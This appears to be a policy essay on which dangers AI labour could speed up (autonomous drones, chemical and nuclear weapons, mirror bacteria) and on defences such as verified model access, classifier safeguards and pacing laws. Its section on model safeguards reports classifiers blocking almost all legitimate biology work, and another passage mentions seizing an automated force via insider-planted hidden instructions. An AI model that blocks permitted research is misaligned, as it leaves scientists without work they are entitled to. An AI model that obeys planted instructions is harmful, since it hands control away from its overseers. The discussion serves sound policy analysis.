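An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Much of what it needs is software for steering, recognising objects and coordinating with other machines. Developers can test that software in thousands of simulations at once, so it could improve nearly as fast as other software. Simulations leave out some of the smoke, radio jamming and odd human behaviour of a real battlefield, so a careful army would also need field trials, though an attacker who doesn't care who gets hurt could skip most of them.

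Part of the danger from autonomous weapons could come early, because armed forces already own many drones and new software could make some of them more autonomous without any new factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that somebody could take over an automated force through a cyberattack or through hidden instructions planted by an insider.

Building a much larger force would take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and infer that somebody could build such a force quickly and in secret. The small volume is better evidence for secrecy than for speed, because eight billion drones is six to seven times the number of smartphones the world makes in a year, and each drone would need a motor, a battery and a chip.

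Factories run by robots could shorten this. Raising output a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, or ten years if output doubles every year and two and a half if it doubles every three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots could eventually make manufacturing grow that fast. But in 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", so the first of those doublings may not come soon. They also note that a swarm currently costs much less to build than to defend against, so even a modest increase in production could matter.

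### Chemical weapons

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with software that normally helps a drug company avoid toxic molecules. They changed it to look for toxic ones instead. In six hours it produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. Some were related to known chemical warfare agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the study, which began as a thought experiment, should be a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to discover drugs.

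The experiment showed that designing candidates had become fast and cheap, but the researchers made none of them, so it did not establish that they would work. Somebody who wanted a weapon would have to obtain the ingredients, many of which governments control, make enough of the substance without being poisoned, and find a way to spread it. A chemical agent can't multiply or pass from person to person as an infection can, so the harm depends heavily on how much they make.

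A shortage of designs has not held attackers back either. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) called the fear of AI-designed agents unreasonable, partly because the world already has enough chemical agents. When Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, for instance, it used sarin, which chemists had discovered in the 1930s. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than one might expect on a crowded subway, even though the cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant.

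This objection is strong but doesn't cover everything. Governments and suppliers rely partly on lists of known agents and ingredients. In March 2026, a working group of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, reported that thousands of possible relatives of known agents are not on current lists. The treaty still bans their use as weapons, but an inspector may not recognise them. The group wants the OPCW to use AI to find such gaps first.

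The same group was more concerned about AI combined with automated laboratories. A customer of a cloud laboratory, which takes orders online, could in principle have a molecule designed and made without touching any chemicals. Checks on who buys ingredients and equipment would then reveal only part of the activity. The OPCW report therefore suggests that companies verify their users and screen requests for prohibited substances. It also notes that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. According to a review it cites, their security risks are manageable if operators and governments act in advance. Ginkgo's self-driving laboratory still needed experienced staff, which suggests that this danger will grow gradually. It could grow faster once laboratories need fewer such people, so automation is a better warning sign than further improvements in molecular design.

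### Nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit skill as well as physics. The American physicists who began the work in the 1940s thought producing the uranium or plutonium would be difficult, but turning it into a bomb would not. Edward Teller recalled a colleague advising him not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

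MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later programme would have to rediscover much of what they knew, even if it had all their documents.

An American experiment from the 1960s suggests that the barrier is lower than that. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience in the field to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they built nothing, so they never faced most of the practical problems that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the physics offers weak protection, but it does little to show that tacit skill doesn't matter.

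The outcome of this dispute matters less for AI labour than one might expect. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country would need to build a nuclear weapon, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, specialists, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. AI could replace some of the specialists and most of the calculations, but not the material or the plants. In the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, the plants that made uranium and plutonium took more than four fifths of the money. Los Alamos took about 4 per cent, so the programme would have cost only that much less if AI had done all the work there for nothing.

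A government that already has the material and the plants could gain more, because AI might help its engineers solve problems faster. Large plants are also hard to hide, which gives other countries time to respond. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills and institutions, and even unlimited AI reasoning would strengthen only part of that network.

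AI could affect the nuclear danger in other ways. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a truly effective missile defence might strike first without fearing retaliation, and that its rivals might attack before the defence was ready. They also think a much larger industrial base could support much larger arsenals. Missile defences and larger arsenals would both require a lot of new hardware, but the danger from a missile defence could begin before it was built.

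### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms use the same form of each of the main building blocks of proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants.

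In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, warned of this danger in the journal *Science*. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to, unless strong new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away, and nobody had yet built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop. That line is hard to draw because single mirror-image molecules can't reproduce and could make useful, longer-lasting drugs.

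Faster biology could bring the danger sooner. A decade from the warning would end in December 2034. If laboratories worked twice as fast from December 2026, as in the earlier illustration for bacteria, the remaining eight years would shrink to four. This calculation is only illustrative, because "at least a decade" is a lower limit and no one has done the work before. AI might also find a shorter route that the scientists didn't foresee.

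Governments and funders have a better chance to act early on mirror bacteria than on the other dangers. Making a mirror bacterium would take a specialised laboratory, money and years of experiments, and few people would have a reason to try, because the organism could harm its makers too. Refusing to fund such projects could therefore prevent anyone from making one for some time, whatever AI can do.

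### The likely order

The table ranks the dangers by how soon AI labour is likely to increase them noticeably, not by how much harm they could do. It includes cyberattacks and biological weapons for comparison. The order is a matter of judgement.

| Danger | Main constraint | Likely place | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Very little for attackers | First, already rising | High | Evidence: tests and incident reports |
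| Mass persuasion | Access to trusted outlets | Early, with modest effects so far | High on timing, low on future effects | Evidence: campaigns that OpenAI caught |
| Surveillance | Access to data, and the law in some countries | Early | Medium | Mostly argument, with evidence of attempts |
| More autonomy for existing drones | Testing in real conditions | Early | Medium | Argument |
| Biological weapons based on known work | Practical skill and materials | Early to middle | Low | Evidence: mixed results from trials with novices |
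| Chemical weapons | Ingredients and production | Middle, sooner if laboratories need fewer skilled staff | Medium | Evidence for fast design, argument for the rest |
| New biological agents designed with AI | Missing data and slow experiments | Late | Low | Mostly argument, with some evidence on the limits of models |
| Very large drone swarms | Manufacturing | Late | Medium | Argument |
| Nuclear weapons in more countries | Uranium or plutonium, and industry | Late | High | Evidence: the history of weapons programmes |
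| Mirror life | Years of experiments that nobody has yet done | Last | Low | Argument: expert judgement |

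## Can defences be made to arrive before the dangers?

People can influence the order in which technologies arrive even when they can't stop any of them. Differential technology development means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. If AI labour brings many dangers forward, it could also bring some protections forward, though others depend on factories and equipment.

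### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival that governments could affect the order in which technologies arrive. But he thought a complete ban on a profitable technology would probably fail, at least if making it took no rare materials or large plants. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors to come first, and biological weapons to come as late as possible. He turned this into a general principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

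In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the principle for research funders and regulators. They suggested delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. For climate change, carbon capture makes a coal plant less harmful (a safety technology), a sea wall protects a town from the consequences (a defensive one), and solar panels do the plant's job with less risk (a substitute). The approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same case under a new name.

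Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He favoured building protections over holding technologies back, partly because he distrusts any central authority with the power to decide who may develop what. Cleaner indoor air and more secure software, for example, protect people without requiring them to trust such an authority.

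### When defence and attack share the same research

Making a live-virus vaccine requires growing the virus. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that useful medicines can also come from poisons, as the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. Funding for defensive biology therefore pays for some knowledge that an attacker could use. Reinhardt, who wants laboratories to record tacit skill for AI training, concedes that there is no airtight way to make AI better at science in general without also helping people who would misuse it.

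This objection applies more to research than to finished protections. An attacker can learn from a paper on how a virus infects cells, but gains nothing from an air filter in a school or a patch on a hospital's computer. Funders who worry about misuse can therefore spend more on installing existing protections.

Planners may also misjudge which technologies are protective. A missile defence could tempt its owner to strike first, and a technology that looks dangerous may later turn out to be necessary for a defence. The risk of misjudgement is a reason to prefer measures that help under many different forecasts. Air filters, for example, remove ordinary flu viruses as well as designed ones, so the money isn't wasted if the forecast about weapons proves wrong.

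### Using AI labour for defence first

Finding and fixing security flaws is mostly thinking, so it matters who gets the best AI labour first and what they use it for. The search of the Linux kernel cost OpenAI $1.2 million. Governments could pay for similar searches of the software that runs water plants and hospital equipment, since its makers may not be able to afford them.

AI labour could also produce software free of whole classes of flaws. In formal verification, programmers write a precise specification of what a program should do and use a proof checker to prove that the code does it. This has required too much labour to be practical for almost all software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel of roughly 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years.

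At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years and cost about $440 million at $95 an hour. If $6 of AI work replaced $95 of human work here too, the cost would fall to about $28 million. Nobody has shown that this price holds for verification, but the first Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, so length alone no longer rules out such proofs.

A proof covers only what the specification describes. If the programmers forgot to require that a hospital's system lock out former employees, the code can be proved correct and still let them in. Somebody also has to install the verified program, which takes as long as installing any other update.

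### Building physical defences beforehand

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved at most two days of those eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on tests and trials, and factories then still had to make the doses.

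Manufacturing, the last part, goes faster if the factories already exist. Suppose the world needs eight billion doses. Factories that together make 500 million a month would take 16 months, and twice as many factories would take eight. AI labour might help engineers run the factories better, but it can't make up for factories that haven't been built.

Trial networks can save time as well. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient on 19 March 2020. Less than three months later, it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial moved fast partly because Britain already had a national health service and a research network with staff in its hospitals. In an emergency, a country that kept such a network ready could test many more treatments designed by AI. The rest of the time, it could use the network to test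 ordinary medicines.

Air filters work even if nobody has identified the pathogen. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, the average level of virus in a well-mixed room is inversely proportional to how fast clean air replaces the old. In a room with two air changes an hour, adding filters equivalent to four more changes cuts that level to a third. Filters do less for somebody sitting next to the infected person, and they have to be installed before they can protect anyone.

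Pathogen monitoring, for instance by sequencing genetic material in sewage, gives every other defence more time. If an outbreak doubles every week and monitoring finds it three weeks earlier, the response begins with an eighth as many infections. To detect a new pathogen, the system has to recognise something suspicious that isn't on any list of known pathogens, and AI could help with that analysis. But people have to install the samplers and run them every week, including in years when they find nothing.

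Better AI might later make all of this cheaper, especially if robots can build factories, which is a reason to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against waiting in their Forethought paper, because some dangers may arrive before AI is capable and trustworthy enough to handle them, and some solutions are feasible only if work starts before the rapid change does. Their argument is strong for filters and monitoring, which already work and take years to install. It is weaker for expensive specialised factories, because the best way to make a vaccine may change before the factories are needed.

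### One model with two sets of safeguards

AI companies can also give defenders a capability before they give it to everyone else. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

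The safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that look for risky requests. In Fable 5, the first version, an older and less capable model answered flagged questions. The application process for Mythos also checks who is asking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams, depending on their work. OpenAI runs a similar scheme for the life sciences. It reviews applicants' biosafety and security controls, then gives those it approves more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons.

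Checking who is asking is useful because dangerous requests are rare and look much like harmless ones. Suppose, using invented rates, ten out of a million biology questions come from people planning harm, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of these while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. It would stop nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless questions. Verification lets many of the harmless users through, though a criminal could steal an approved account, and an approved scientist could have bad intentions.

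In cybersecurity, the arrangement has given defenders several months to prepare. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Mythos Preview went to a strictly limited group in early April 2026. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*. The public got a model of this class, with safeguards, on 9 June. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cyber, so they would match Mythos Preview in about October or November. The organisations Anthropic chose therefore had roughly half a year before attackers could download an equivalent model without safeguards.

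This has hindered legitimate researchers, especially in biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that interventions occurred in under 5 per cent of all sessions in June. Biology, however, was almost completely blocked. Some users reported that harmless requests triggered interventions that stopped their work halfway through a task. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' rules and cut the number of biology questions that went to the older model by about 85 per cent.

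That change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists*, published three weeks later, said that Fable would keep blocking professional biology and drug development, so most biologists had to use weaker models while the company set up its access programme. A virologist working on a vaccine is the kind of defender who should have the best tools early. Applying for access may also be easier for a large drug company with compliance staff than for a small university laboratory.

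Whether blocking a model is worth the drawbacks depends on how much the model would help an attacker. Constantin reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 could give someone trying to make a biological weapon "significant uplift". The published trials with novices don't show an effect that clear, but they used models from mid-2025. Strict safeguards are easier to justify for the few topics closest to weapons than for all of biology, and Anthropic has moved towards this narrower approach since June.

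Restricting access to a model helps only until an open-weight model has the same ability. After that, a blocked virologist and a would-be attacker can both download the open model, and the restriction protects hardly anyone. In biology, physical obstacles such as checks on DNA orders would remain.

### Slowing the strongest models

Pacing would delay the next model, whereas restricted access delays wider use of an existing one. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for slower development in September. Major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

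*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law for the companies with the strongest models. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself.

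The wait would slow progress by less than its length, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose the next model takes six months of work with the old AI, and the new AI would double the speed. Without a rule, the work takes three months. With a wait of 75 days, or 2.5 months, researchers do 2.5 months' worth of work at the old speed and the remaining 3.5 months' worth in 1.75 months, which makes 4.25 months in total. The delay is 1.25 months, or about 38 days. In general it is

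delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

where w is the wait and k is how much the new model speeds up research, provided the old model couldn't finish the job within the wait. If k is 1.1, a 75-day wait costs about a week, and if k is 10 it costs 68 days. So the rule would do little while AI contributes little to its own development, and would slow progress most when the feedback became strong.

The wait would improve safety only if outside testers had access during it. At present, the companies decide whether to grant that access. In September, Anthropic reportedly excluded the AI Security Institute from pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The episode is awkward for Anthropic, which wants outside tests to be compulsory, but it also illustrates why a voluntary system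 may not be enough.

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, likewise describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". The suspicion is reasonable, because audits and inside evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than Anthropic, and a company that helps write the tests can design them around what it already does.

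The accusation of regulatory capture fits the proposed wait less well than it fits the audits, because the wait would bind the developer of the strongest model first, and competitors could catch up in the meantime. A law could also exempt companies whose training runs are below a certain size and let a public body choose the testers. Whether it included those provisions would be better evidence about capture than Amodei's motives are.

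A harder problem is that an American law wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. If a foreign competitor is six months behind, each 38-day delay uses up a fifth of the lead. Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China on safety while limiting its access to advanced chips, but the chip limits may make agreement harder to reach.

### What a delay costs patients

Slower AI would also delay medicines. If a new treatment would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, getting it 38 days later would mean about 10,000 more deaths. Patients would hardly notice one short delay in AI progress because trials take so long, but those deaths would still occur. Ten such delays would postpone the treatment by about a year.

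A wait that prevented a disaster could still save more lives than were lost by waiting. If a disaster would kill ten million people, a wait that lowered its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save 10,000 lives on average. Nobody can measure such a small change, so supporters and opponents of pacing can each assume a figure that favours their position.

Faster trials could offset some of the harm from delay. Enrolling patients now takes about 16 months, and cutting that by five or six weeks would make up for one delay. A targeted delay also does less harm than a general one. Halting work on mirror bacteria would leave almost all medical research unaffected, whereas slowing AI would affect every field that uses it.

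### A timing example

Suppose a developer discovers today that its new model has a dangerous capability. The capability becomes public after m months, when anyone can download a model that has it. Defenders start work in month s, and their defence takes d months to deploy. The public is then exposed for

gap = s + d − m

months. A negative gap would mean that the defence was ready early. In the table, the cyber defence is finding, patching and updating ordinary office software, with d = 8 and m = 6. The biological defence is installing filters and monitoring and building vaccine plants, with d = 60 and m = 24. Only the six months have a basis in measurement, namely the lag of open-weight models.

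| What defenders and developers do | Gap in cyber | Gap in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start when the capability becomes public | 8 months | 60 months |
| Defenders start today | 2 months | 36 months |
| They start today and deploy in a quarter less time | None | 21 months |
| They start today, and the capability becomes public 2 months later | None | 34 months |
| They started three years ago | Not possible without the model | None |

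Early access is the most realistic measure in cybersecurity because companies already provide it, and in this example it closes three quarters of the gap. Faster deployment is realistic for programs that update themselves, but much less so for a factory that stops once a year. There, d might be 18 months, and the gap would still be 12 months even with an immediate start.

Delaying public access to the capability would take cooperation from every developer of strong open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so it is the least likely of the three. Delay helps defenders only if they can use the model before the public can. If a company postpones training the model, defenders also get it later, and the gap in cyber stays the same.

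Early access to a model matters much less in biology, since an electrician can install filters without it. Delaying the dangerous model would help, because the building work could continue in the meantime, but a two-month delay would close little of a three-year gap. Restrictions on the riskiest biology questions might increase m by more, at least until open models catch up.

Of the steps in the table, only starting before the danger appears closes the gap in biology. This is technically realistic because filters, sewage monitoring and vaccine plants already exist. The obstacle is money, because a spare vaccine plant would stand idle in most years and earn nothing while it did. Companies are therefore unlikely to build enough spare capacity unless governments pay them to keep it ready.
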